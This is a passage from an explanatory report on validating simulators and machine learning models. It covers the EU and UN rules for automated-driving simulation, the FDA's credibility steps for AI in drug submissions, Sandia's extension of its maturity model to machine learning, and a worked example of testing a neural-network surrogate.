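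For validation, the regulation suggests measures such as the detection rate, positions and speeds over time, and when braking begins. Suppose a cyclist crosses the test track 100 times, and the real radar detects him by the time he is 30 metres away in 88 of the crossings. In 100 simulated crossings, the simulated radar does so in 96. The difference of 8 percentage points is within the 10 that the manufacturer has chosen to permit, so the model passes. However, the simulation produces only 4 missed detections, a third of the real radar's 12.

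The regulation allows this because the manufacturer sets the threshold. The authority can reject the justification, but it has no official number to cite. The manufacturer may also choose whether to validate the sensor model alone, the sensor together with its surroundings, or the whole toolchain. A model that passes alone may still give misleading results when it receives unrealistic input from another model, as with the coupled models of the fire and the foam.

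Finally, the manufacturer has to work out how uncertain the results are and add safety margins where necessary. With 12 misses in 100 crossings, the real radar's miss rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 20%. The manufacturer must "aim" to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, a weaker requirement than the PCMM's at level 2.

The hardest evidence to produce is probably validation in the rare conditions that made simulation attractive. If the manufacturer claims that the radar misses a cyclist in heavy rain less than once in 10,000 crossings, then by the calculation used for fatal crashes, the team would need about 30,000 real crossings in heavy rain without a miss. Under the regulation, manufacturers are nevertheless expected to choose their validation scenarios so well that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios, which no affordable series of tests can guarantee.

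Richter, a simulator specialist, told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International that traffic behaviour, weather and materials can be hard to simulate, and that sensor models need improvement. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London writes that his employer rFpro, which sells driving simulators, compared its camera model with both theory and experimental data, but the company reports comparing its simulated lighting, fog and cloud only with theoretical data. In Oberkampf and colleagues' terms, a comparison with theory is closer to verification than validation. A camera model that is accurate in clear air may therefore still give false results in simulated fog.

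### The UN regulations of June 2026

The EU assessment drew on work at the United Nations. In March 2022, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules discussed guidelines on a "New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving". According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules, the European Commission's representative said that the EU had taken the guidelines' concepts into account in its own legislation. Siemens reproduces a chart of the credibility framework from the guidelines and notes that the assessment extends to how a company manages its models and simulations. The guidelines were not binding, but a working paper of July 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), proposed turning them into provisions on virtual testing for future regulations.

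The forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations because countries have signed different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 serves mainly countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not automatically become national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country that has signed the treaty is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation, but can decline by giving written reasons.

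According to London's summary, the January draft required manufacturers to describe the scope, assumptions, limitations and uncertainties of their toolchains, estimate numerical errors, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. It set no minimum fidelity or accuracy threshold, but required quality in proportion to the risk. Shortly before the vote, an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph on documenting the scope and limitations of each toolchain. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that explains part of the draft UN Regulation states that the authority's confirmatory tests may also be virtual, and should stay within what the toolchain can do. If the manufacturer defines the toolchain's scope too broadly, the authority may make the same mistake in its own tests.

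UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the credibility criteria for virtual tools as strict. How strict they are in practice will depend partly on a guidance document that was still a draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum will consider the draft in November and may adopt it in March 2027.

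### Objections from the industry

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported the global regulation but criticised its section on simulation. It called the requirements "extremely prescriptive" because some concern the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could not tell when they had tested enough.

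London partly answers the second complaint. A simulator's accuracy depends on how the user configures it, which makes toolchains very hard to compare, and he thinks this is probably why the draft has no threshold. An industry group that includes rFpro is trying to develop standard measures of simulation quality. London has a commercial interest in mandatory simulation, but his explanation is plausible. A tolerance of 5 metres was acceptable for the shuttle at 40 km/h but could be far too large for a faster vehicle.

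The two complaints are also connected. Without an agreed measure of a simulator's accuracy, regulators can examine little except the process and the people, so removing the process requirements now would leave them very little to examine. The Alliance prefers measurable criteria for particular scenarios, which would be better if somebody could supply them. In the cyclist scenario, such a criterion might limit how many of the real radar's misses the simulated radar fails to reproduce.

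In December 2025, while the drafting was under way, the carmakers' association OICA proposed clearer requirements for keeping the data from simulation validation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

Either side's case is hard to judge without trials of the assessment. The French project PRISSMA ran a simulation campaign with three generated scenarios and also reported on tests in a controlled environment. Such work can show how well a simulator matches reality, but not whether authorities would assess it consistently. To test consistency, two authorities would have to read the same handbook separately and then compare their verdicts on each factor, as the assessors of software organisations did. If authorities' verdicts differ, a manufacturer could apply to whichever authority is easiest to satisfy.

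Reports on vehicles in use may eventually provide some evidence about a simulator's accuracy. EU manufacturers must report every year on safety-relevant events and show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment before launch. Fatal crashes will remain too rare to test the simulator's predictions. The EU's small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, although the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 kilometres a year, they would need more than six years to cover 480 million kilometres. Minor collisions and emergency manoeuvres happen more often, so authorities could compare their frequency with the simulator's predictions.

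### Simulators partly learned from data

A manufacturer might replace the program that simulates the radar with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a radar detects in a given scene. The EU assessment has no specific clause for such a model, so the general requirements apply, and some of them are poorly suited to it.

The regulation defines a model parameter as a value that analysts have to infer from real-world data. The weights of a neural network match this definition, and manufacturers have to give a distribution or confidence interval for critical parameters that they cannot determine exactly. This is routine for a radar model with three adjustable parameters but hardly practical for a network with millions of weights, and an assessor would learn nothing about how the network represents cyclists from an interval for a single weight. Code verification is also much less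 useful for a neural network, because the program may carry out the arithmetic perfectly even though the network has learned to leave out the false echoes that wet roads can produce.

Other requirements become more important when the simulator uses a trained network. The manufacturer must search the range of inputs widely enough to find combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. This is a sensible way to look for gaps in what the network has learned. If the network adds random noise, the manufacturer must describe how much its output varies and be able to repeat any run exactly. The manufacturer must also show that the validation data cover the functions the simulator is meant to imitate.

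However, Part 4 does not explicitly require separate data for training and validation. Suppose the manufacturer trains the network on 10,000 recorded crossings and then validates it on 500 of the same recordings. The network may reproduce those 500 almost perfectly because it has memorised them, and do much worse with a cyclist who was not in the training data. An authority could reject this evidence as a poor test of the intended use, but only if it noticed the overlap, and for that the handbook would have to identify every recording used for training.

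## The FDA's credibility steps for AI models in drug submissions

A drug company that submits results from an AI model to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should explain how it kept its test data separate from its training data. The EU's assessment of vehicle simulators does not explicitly require this explanation. The FDA gives this advice in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its guidance on AI models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Such a model might replace some animal tests, predict how the body processes a drug, or sort reports of side effects. The guidance does not cover AI that searches for new drugs or helps to write a submission. It isn't binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

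The FDA issued the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and allowed 90 days for comments. In mid-2026 the agency still called it a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page, and no final version seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the 2025 text remains current. A final version may have a different title, because under an executive order federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

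The guidance has seven steps. The first three draw on ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for assessing physics-based models of medical devices.

### Influence and consequence

The FDA explains these three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The trials showed that some participants were at low risk, and the company now wants an AI model to identify such participants so that they can go home. Drug B is an injection that comes in vials holding several doses. Its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images.

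In step 1, the company states the *question of interest*, which is the decision or concern that the model addresses. In step 2, it defines the *context of use*, including what the model does, how the company will use its output and whether other evidence will help answer the question. In step 3, it assesses the *model risk*, which combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer would be. The FDA wants companies to consider both how likely and how severe that outcome is.

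| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the specified volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides, from participants' initial characteristics and laboratory values | The model checks every vial, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
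| Decision consequence | High: a participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The PCMM links its levels to much the same two factors, consequence and reliance on the simulation. The FDA's chart shows risk rising with either rating, but the agency gives no formula for combining them. The company, its experts and the agency use their judgment to set the ratings. The company has to rate the consequence as if the model did not exist, so measuring a sample of Drug B lowers the model's influence but not the consequence of releasing a badly filled vial.

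Whether the sample justifies a "low" rating depends on how many vials a fault affects. Suppose technicians measure 50 vials from each large batch. If the AI system misses a pump fault that underfills 10% of the vials, the sample is almost certain to include at least one underfilled vial. If the fault affects only 1% of the vials, the chance is about 40%. To catch a fault that affects few vials, the manufacturer still relies mainly on the model.

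### From the plan to the verdict

The FDA ends both examples at step 3 because the appropriate evidence depends on the details of each project. The numbers below continue the Drug A example, but they are invented.

In step 4, the company writes a credibility assessment plan that describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, its data and training, and the planned tests. The FDA may request very little of this information for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model like this one it may request everything on its list and more. The criteria for acceptable performance should also be stricter when the risk is high, but the FDA sets no numbers.

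Suppose 5% of participants have the reaction. Overall accuracy would be a poor criterion, since a model that rated everyone low-risk would be right 95% of the time. The company instead proposes that fewer than 1% of the participants rated low-risk may have the reaction. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate, so the company requires the upper end of a 95% interval to be below 1%. It then discusses the risk rating and the plan with the FDA, which "strongly encourages" such early meetings.

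In step 5, the company carries out the plan. It runs the model on the records of 600 participants from a trial that played no part in the model's development:

| Model's verdict | Had the reaction | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 28 | 172 | 200 |
| Low risk | 2 | 398 | 400 |
| Total | 30 | 570 | 600 |

The model caught 28 of the 30 reactions (93%). Of the 400 participants it classified as low-risk, 2 (0.5%) had the reaction. But the 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the model fails the company's criterion. If the company sent 1,000 such participants home, it should expect about 5 reactions but could not rule out 18.

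In step 6, the company reports the results and any deviations from the plan, such as excluding participants whose laboratory values were missing. The company may include the report in its submission or keep it available in case the FDA requests it, perhaps during an inspection, so it should ask which the agency expects.

In step 7, the company or the FDA determines whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the evidence is too weak for the risk, the FDA lists several ways forward. For Drug A, the company could:

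- add other evidence, such as a blood test six hours after the dose, so that the model has less influence;
- test the model more rigorously or add development data;
- introduce safeguards, such as a wearable monitor for participants at home;
- try another type of model;
- narrow the context of use or give up on it.

Relying on more testing alone might be slow. If the reaction rate in the low-risk group stayed at 0.5%, the company would need about 1,600 low-risk participants instead of 400 to bring the upper end of the interval below 1%.

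The blood test may be a quicker solution. If it detects 80% of the reactions that the model misses, the reaction rate among participants who go home falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the upper end of the interval falls from 1.8% to about 0.4%. The model would no longer be the only basis for the decision, so its risk might drop to medium, as with Drug B, even though its accuracy is unchanged. The FDA might then accept less evidence about the model. The company would instead have to provide evidence about the blood test, especially that it works on the participants whom the model misjudges, because both might fail on the same unusual patients.

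### Data that stand in for equations

Physics-based models get much of their behaviour from equations that scientists have tested elsewhere. A model fitted to data lacks this support, so the FDA wants detailed information about the data. They should be relevant, with enough representative participants, and reliable, meaning accurate, complete and traceable. If the earlier trials of Drug A included few people over 70, the model may have too little data to estimate their risk well. The company should also explain who labelled the data and how. If one hospital recorded mild reactions and another ignored them, the model's predictions may reflect that difference in recording rather than the patients' risk.

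The FDA distinguishes three sets of data. Developers fit the model to *training data*, compare a few versions of it on *tuning data*, and measure the performance of the finished model on *test data*. Many machine learning specialists call the tuning data "validation data". The FDA avoids that term, which would also confuse engineers who use "validation" to mean comparing a model's results with experiments.

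Results on the tuning data tend to overstate how well a model performs. Suppose a company uses tuning data with 50 reactions to compare 20 versions of its model, each of which would detect 80% of reactions in the long run. If the versions made unrelated errors, the luckiest would appear to detect about 90%. Versions trained on the same data share many errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the company still needs fresh data to measure it.

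Splitting the records at random may not make the test data independent. If some participants received several doses, records from the same person could end up in both the training and the test data. If one laboratory served all the earlier trials, the model may also depend on that laboratory's instruments, and testing it on data from those trials would not reveal the problem. The FDA suggests taking test data from a different clinical trial or healthcare system, or from different batches of a product. It allows some overlap if the company explains and justifies it.

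When a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to test the two together, because testing the model alone wouldn't show how the person affects the results. If a doctor makes the final decision about each participant in the Drug A study, she might correct some of the model's mistakes, but she might also trust it when her own judgment would have been better.

A well-tested model can become less accurate when new data differ from its training data, a problem the FDA calls *data drift*. The FDA usually assesses results from one point in time, but a factory may use a model for years. For example, the maker of Drug B might switch to slightly tinted glass, which would make the liquid's surface harder to see. Manufacturers should plan which performance measures to monitor, how often to check them and what will trigger a new test, with more oversight for riskier models. Drug B's manufacturer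 could compare the AI system's readings with the technicians' measurements from each batch.

If the model changes, the manufacturer may have to repeat some of the credibility work and report the change to the FDA, even if the model adapted without human intervention. The manufacturer can ask the FDA to agree in advance to certain changes, and can then make them without submitting them first.

### A proposal instead of a table

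The FDA has the company propose the evidence for its AI model and then judges that evidence, rather than scoring the model against a table of levels. Some researchers have written such a table by extending the PCMM to machine learning. The FDA's approach allows the criterion to address the decision directly. For example, a limit of 1% on reactions at home concerns the participants' safety, whereas a PCMM score of 3 for validation would not show whether the model was accurate enough to justify sending anyone home. The FDA also doesn't have to rewrite a table whenever developers invent a new type of model.

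The two also differ in the order of the work, since PCMM assessors score the evidence before the project sets its requirements, whereas under the FDA's steps the company sets its criteria before it sees the results. If the company has shown the FDA its 1% limit, it can't quietly raise the limit to 2% after the model fails. But early meetings are voluntary, and this protection is weaker if the company never discusses its plan with the agency.

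The main loss is comparability, because two companies with similar models could agree on different limits with different reviewers, and outsiders would have no common scale to compare them on. The company also makes the first assessment of its own model's risk, and a lower rating means less work. A fixed table would not solve all of this, because Sandia's assessors often disagreed about written descriptors too, but it would give companies a standard to prepare for before they talk to the regulator.

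### Requests for more detail

Tala Fakhouri, who worked on the draft guidance at the FDA and was one of its official contacts, now advises drug companies at Parexel, which runs clinical trials for them. In an interview for *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong* (Trang, 2026), she said that the FDA kept the guidance flexible on purpose, but that companies interpret it as conservatively as possible because they fear inspections. She has urged former colleagues to publish more examples of how to validate AI tools. Her employer may benefit from the confusion, but she is also criticising her own work. Her request is reasonable because the draft's two examples stop just before the point where the company must choose its evidence.

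Old rules also make companies cautious. Fakhouri described a large company that wanted to use Claude, an AI model, to translate its code into another programming language. The company tried to follow software guidance from 2002, under which firms used to save a screenshot of every click. She called this "insane" for a tool that may give a different answer each time. The company could instead run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results, which would test the translated code regardless of how Claude produced it.

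Case-by-case judgment also depends on experienced reviewers. Fakhouri says that the FDA's 2025 job cuts eliminated an office that made sure staff knew about and applied new guidance, and that inexperienced reviewers tend to avoid risk. However, the FDA's inspectors helped develop the AI draft and received training on it, which she would like to see more often.

In July 2026 the FDA's drug centre announced plans for a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical studies, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The supplement might replace some of the old rules that Fakhouri complained about, though she told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year.

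According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the acting director of the FDA's drug centre said that an expert from a manufacturer's quality unit must review and authorise any output of an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The FDA had just warned a manufacturer that used AI to write its product specifications and procedures. It is unclear whether the rule also covers a system like the one for Drug B, which is probably not an "agent" in the usual sense. If it does, someone would have to confirm the system's reading for every vial, and using it would save the manufacturer little work.

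## Extending the Predictive Capability Maturity Model to machine learning

*Scientific machine learning* is machine learning used to replace, complement or quickly approximate scientific simulation models. *Scientific ML for National Security* (Oldfield, 2023) gives an example from fusion research, where each simulation needs millions of atomic physics calculations. A neural network trained on detailed versions of these calculations gave a roughly tenfold speedup. Such a network is a surrogate, like the quick formula in the tank challenge.

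Sandia would like to use machine learning models for nuclear weapons work. In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) explains that this is difficult because the data are often sparse and the questions require extrapolation beyond them, which neural networks do badly. She and her Sandia colleagues have therefore started to adapt the PCMM, and the laboratory's five-year goal is to move towards a certification process for trusted AI.

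### What happens to the six elements

The adapted elements in the table come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*.

| 2007 element | Adapted element | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | The model has to represent the real system | Assessors ask whether the training data cover the intended use |
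| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | The model has to capture the important phenomena | A network can violate a law such as conservation of energy |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Version control and regular tests | There may be no equations to solve, and so no expected order of convergence |
| Solution verification | Solution explainability | Checks of inputs and outputs | Errors come from the training as well as from a mesh |
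| Model validation | Validation | Comparison with measurements that played no part in building the model | Agreement with the original simulation can pass for agreement with reality |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty | The network's weights and structure are uncertain too |

Data come first because a learned model depends on them for almost everything. If the engineer's analyst trains a network on 5,000 simulated fires around undamaged housings, the network has no basis for predicting a fire around a dented one, even if the original simulation modeled every bolt.

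*Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes an earlier Sandia project that dealt with this element under the name "data verification and model qualification". The project's data were signals from non-destructive tests of stockpile components, sorted into categories by a trained classifier. The team wanted to find the features that best distinguish the categories, use them to judge the quality of the training data, and separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty in the output. The project's published aims do not include maturity levels.

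Code verification changes the most. Developers can still test the training software by giving it data from a known formula and checking that the network learns the formula. This would reveal a mistake such as two swapped inputs, but it wouldn't show whether the weights of the finished network produce correct temperatures.

Testers can partly replace the missing exact solution with relations that every correct answer must satisfy. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses mirror symmetry and conservation laws, and requires an explicit statement of when each relation is valid. For a symmetrical housing, wind from the left and wind from the right should give the same peak temperature. If the network predicts 138 °C for one and 149 °C for the other, at least one prediction is wrong, even if nobody knows the true value. If the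 housing has a dent on the left side, the relation no longer holds and the test would raise a false alarm. Passing is weaker evidence than a measured order of convergence, because a network that predicts 20 °C for every input would also pass the symmetry test.

For solution verification, developers sometimes cite a theorem that a sufficiently large network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Acquesta considers this guarantee necessary but not sufficient in practice, because training can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. Analysts can see part of this error by training the same network several times from different random starting weights.

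In a talk, Acquesta said the elements for validation and uncertainty quantification are unchanged, and her slides reprint the 2007 descriptors for uncertainty. Those descriptors may be harder to apply to machine learning, however. For a model that combines equations with a network, she lists uncertainty from the equations' parameters, the network's weights and structure, numerical error and the form of the model, all of which the analyst has to combine. The level 3 descriptor requires a "comprehensive" treatment, which gives the analyst little help in combining them.

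Sandia has not settled on one version of the adapted PCMM. Oldfield's and Acquesta's slides merge the two verification elements into one and add a separate one for explainability. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (2024), Kirsch, Rider and Fathi tried an adapted PCMM on a network that predicts the forces on an aircraft wing. Their slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024), keep both verification elements and treat explainability as part of them. So far, only explainability seems to have a published set of new level descriptors.

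### A learned correction in an epidemic model

Acquesta's main example is a model of an epidemic that divides the population N into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered people. The basic version leaves out quarantine. A neural network can supply the missing part, Q, while the equations keep what epidemiologists already know. In simplified form:

daily change in infected people = β × S × I / N − γ × I − Q × I

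β is the rate at which the disease spreads, and γ is the rate at which people recover. The true Q for a real epidemic is unknown, so the researchers made synthetic data from a network with known parameters to test whether training could find them. It could, even with limited data. But training failed when the only data was the final number of recovered people, because too many different epidemics lead to the same number.

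If Q is constant, for example, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease depends only on the ratio R = β / (γ + Q), through the equation z = 1 − e^(−R × z).

| | β | γ | Q | R | Eventually infected | Infected without quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 80% | 94% |
| Epidemic B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2 | 80% | 98% |

Both sets of values fit the final count perfectly, but they give different estimates of how much the quarantine achieved. A health minister who wants to end the quarantine needs to know which set is right.

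Tests with synthetic data check whether a learned model can recover a known answer, roughly as manufactured solutions do for a conventional code. They are somewhat easier than tests with real data because the synthetic epidemic has exactly the structure built into the model. For a real epidemic, the known equations may be missing more than a quarantine term.

### Maturity levels for explanations

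Machine learning researchers often try to build trust in a network by explaining its output. Acquesta argues that these explanations need grading too. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes levels for doing so. Explanations can be *local*, covering a single prediction, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour as a whole.

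| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a black-box model | No justification | Partial answer to why a more complex model is better | Full answer | Rigorous answer |
| Explanations | None | Some, local or global | Both kinds, with an assessment of them | Both kinds, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgment only | Informal, inside the institution | Formal, by people outside the team | Independent, by people outside the institution |
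| Assumption that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | The team relies on it | Many strong assumptions | Some assumptions | No significant assumptions |

The headings tie each level to the consequence of the decision and the model's influence on it. Sandia's revisers had removed that link from the PCMM in 2013. The review row is clearer about who counts as independent than the 2007 report was.

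The top row allows black-box models. But if a simple formula with a few squared terms reproduced the fire program's peak temperatures to within 3.0 °C, and a network did so to within 2.7 °C, the analyst would have trouble justifying the network.

An explanation only approximates the network, so it is important to assess how good the approximation is. Suppose an explanation attributes 3 °C of extra heating to each additional metre per second of wind. The analyst increases the wind in the network's input by 1 m/s, and the prediction rises by 3.1 °C, so the explanation describes the network well. She then makes the same change in the fire program, and the temperature rises by only 0.5 °C, which shows that the network overestimates the effect of wind. If the first check had failed, she could have learned little about the network from the explanation.

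Goode and colleagues illustrate the setting with the epidemic model and its learned correction, but they don't score it, and in 2024 they still listed worked examples as future work. They acknowledge that explainability has no agreed standards, and assessors will probably disagree about words such as "partial" and "rigorous", as they did about the PCMM's own descriptors. In their 2025 poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, they still call the levels the "current state" and give better ways of measuring an explanation's fidelity as the next step.

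The engineer can't measure the model's predictive accuracy for a fire around a damaged housing, so an explanation that revealed an absurd dependence on wind would be one of the few warnings available to her. Some statisticians would still question whether explanations deserve this much attention. Kirsch and colleagues cite Breiman, who regarded predictive accuracy as the goal of modelling, which is a strong argument where somebody can measure that accuracy.

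### Sixteen recommendations without scores

Lorena Barba, an engineering professor at George Washington University, and her co-authors chose a different format in *Verification and validation for trustworthy scientific machine learning* (2025). The paper has since appeared in a journal, according to GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026). It makes 16 recommendations in four areas, of which these are the main ones:

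| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | State the model's purpose and what is already known; specify the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and application; select the quantities of interest; document the model's structure |
| Verification | Test the code on idealised problems; test the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation | Calibrate probabilistically; validate against requirements specific to the purpose; quantify the uncertainty of predictions |
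| Continuous credibility building | Document the data and how they were processed; measure the model's sensitivities; document the choice of hyperparameters |

The recommendation to specify four sets of conditions may be the most useful. For the switch, the analyst might write that she tested the code on made-up temperature fields, trained the network on winds of up to 8 metres per second, validated it with burns in winds of up to 6, and wants to apply it to dented housings in winds of up to 10. Readers could then see that the intended application goes beyond the conditions used for training and validation.

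The last area reflects how people develop learned models. A conventional modeller usually knows the equations before seeing the results. A network's developer chooses data, a structure and *hyperparameters* (settings such as the number of layers), trains the network, looks at its errors, changes something and trains it again. After 200 rounds, the developer has fitted these choices to the data used for checking, as with the FDA's tuning data. A final report that describes only the chosen network leaves this out, so the developer has to keep records during development.

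Barba and her co-authors wanted to guide transparent modelling, not create a rigid checklist. Their advice also has to suit both models that support scientific claims and research on new algorithms. A required level for validation would make little sense for an algorithm that nobody has applied to a real system. As a result, a decision maker can't use their advice to set a minimum level or compare two projects.

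Users may turn the advice into a checklist anyway. An appendix to *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) ticks off the recommendations and points to the relevant sections. It marks probabilistic calibration as not applicable because the project did not have to infer unknown causes from observations. The checklist makes the evidence easy to find, but it doesn't show how much work went into each item.

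### A neural network in place of the fire program

The engineer wants results for thousands of fires, and the fire program takes 10 hours to simulate each one. Her analyst runs it 1,000 times, varying the wind, fuel supply, foam properties and dents. The analyst then trains a neural network on 800 of the runs to predict the switch's peak temperature and keeps the other 200 for testing. The numbers in this example are invented.

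She first trains networks of three sizes on increasing amounts of data, the counterpart of mesh refinement. The table gives the typical error on the test runs in °C, averaged over several random starts.

| Training runs | 300 weights | 5,000 weights | 80,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 800 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Each time the data double, she calculates the rate of improvement:

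a = ln(error before / error after) / ln(2)

For the smallest network, the rate is about 0.5 for the first two doublings and then drops to ln(4.0/3.4)/ln(2) = 0.23, because the network is too small to benefit much from more data. The middle network still improves at a rate of 0.49, so halving its error would take about four times as many runs, or 3,200. The largest network does no better. If the error varies by 0.2 °C between random starts, the difference between 2.7 and 2.8 °C could be due to chance.

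Unlike a mesh study, this one has no theoretical order of convergence to compare with the measured rate, and the analyst shouldn't extrapolate to a "settled" value. With dozens of candidate networks, she would also need a disciplined way to choose among them. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi, 2024) presents a systematic search through types and structures of networks.

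The engineer would have learned almost nothing from errors on the training data. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), networks that predicted temperatures all reached a maximum training error of 2 to 3 degrees, whatever the number of samples. The error on new cases fell as the data grew, then levelled off between 300 and 400 samples because a few cases lay outside the training range. The highest temperature in the training data acted as a soft upper limit on the predictions, so the engineer's network would tend to underestimate the hottest fires, which is a dangerous kind of error.

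A network with a small average error can also estimate the probability of a rare event poorly. *Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (2026) tests a network that predicts how a beam bends, including the roughly 1% chance that it bends too far. More training data cut the average error from 1.20% to 0.32%, but the error in the probability fell only from 0.32 to 0.20 percentage points, which is still a fifth of the probability itself. The analyst should therefore rerun the fire program for a sample of fires with predicted temperatures near 150 °C and check how many predictions fall on the wrong side of that temperature.

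### Holding out whole conditions

The 200 test runs were selected at random, so nearly every one has almost the same wind and dent as some of the training runs. To find out how well the network performs on unfamiliar fires, the analyst removes all the runs of a certain kind, trains the network on the rest and tests it on the runs she removed.

| Runs removed from training | Typical error | Average bias |
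|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.7 °C | None |
| Winds of 5 to 6 metres per second | 3.3 °C | None |
| Winds above 8 metres per second | 9.5 °C | 8 °C too low |
| Dents deeper than 3 cm | 13 °C | 11 °C too low |

The network can interpolate between winds in its training data but does badly outside their range. The final network, trained on all 800 runs, will do better on deep dents than the last row indicates, because its training data include some. The row shows roughly what to expect if an accident leaves a dent deeper than any in the data. If the predicted peak is 144 °C and the network has underestimated it by 11 °C, the true peak is 155 °C, which is above the 150 °C limit.

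In a comparable test, Kirsch and colleagues trained their wing network on simulations at three Reynolds numbers (a measure of flow conditions), 2, 6 and 8.95 million, and compared its predictions with experiments at 4 million. The predictions were about as accurate there as at the other three. The researchers expect similar accuracy at any point between training points, which is reasonable where forces change smoothly but risky near a sudden change. They had excluded steep angles, where the air begins to separate from the wing and the lift changes abruptly. Their follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, compares performance near the edges of the training data with performance further inside.

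### Whether 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes

The analyst also wants the network to give a range with each prediction. She trains 20 copies from different random starts and uses the spread of their predictions to calculate intervals that should contain the fire program's answer 90% of the time. The actual rate may differ. According to *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (2026), the uncertainty estimates built into classical surrogates are not necessarily well calibrated. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) warns that surrogates often underestimate uncertainty, especially when they extrapolate.

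So she counts how many of the 200 test results fall inside their intervals:

| Wind (metres per second) | Test runs | Inside the interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 80 | 79 | 99% |
| 4 to 8 | 80 | 75 | 94% |
| Above 8 | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The total is exactly right, but the intervals are too wide in light winds and much too narrow in strong ones. Chance can't explain the 65% coverage in strong winds. With correct intervals, she would expect 36 of the 40 runs to fall inside, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.9, and the observed 26 is more than five standard deviations below that. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) recommends checking calibration separately for each group when a decision, like hers, depends on missed cases.

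A simple repair is to divide each error in strong winds by half the width of its interval and sort the 40 ratios. If the 37th smallest (90% of 41, rounded up) is 1.9, making the intervals 1.9 times as wide should bring their coverage to about 90%. A prediction of 144 ± 5 °C becomes 144 ± 9.5 °C, which includes the switch's limit. She then needs fresh runs to check the wider intervals.

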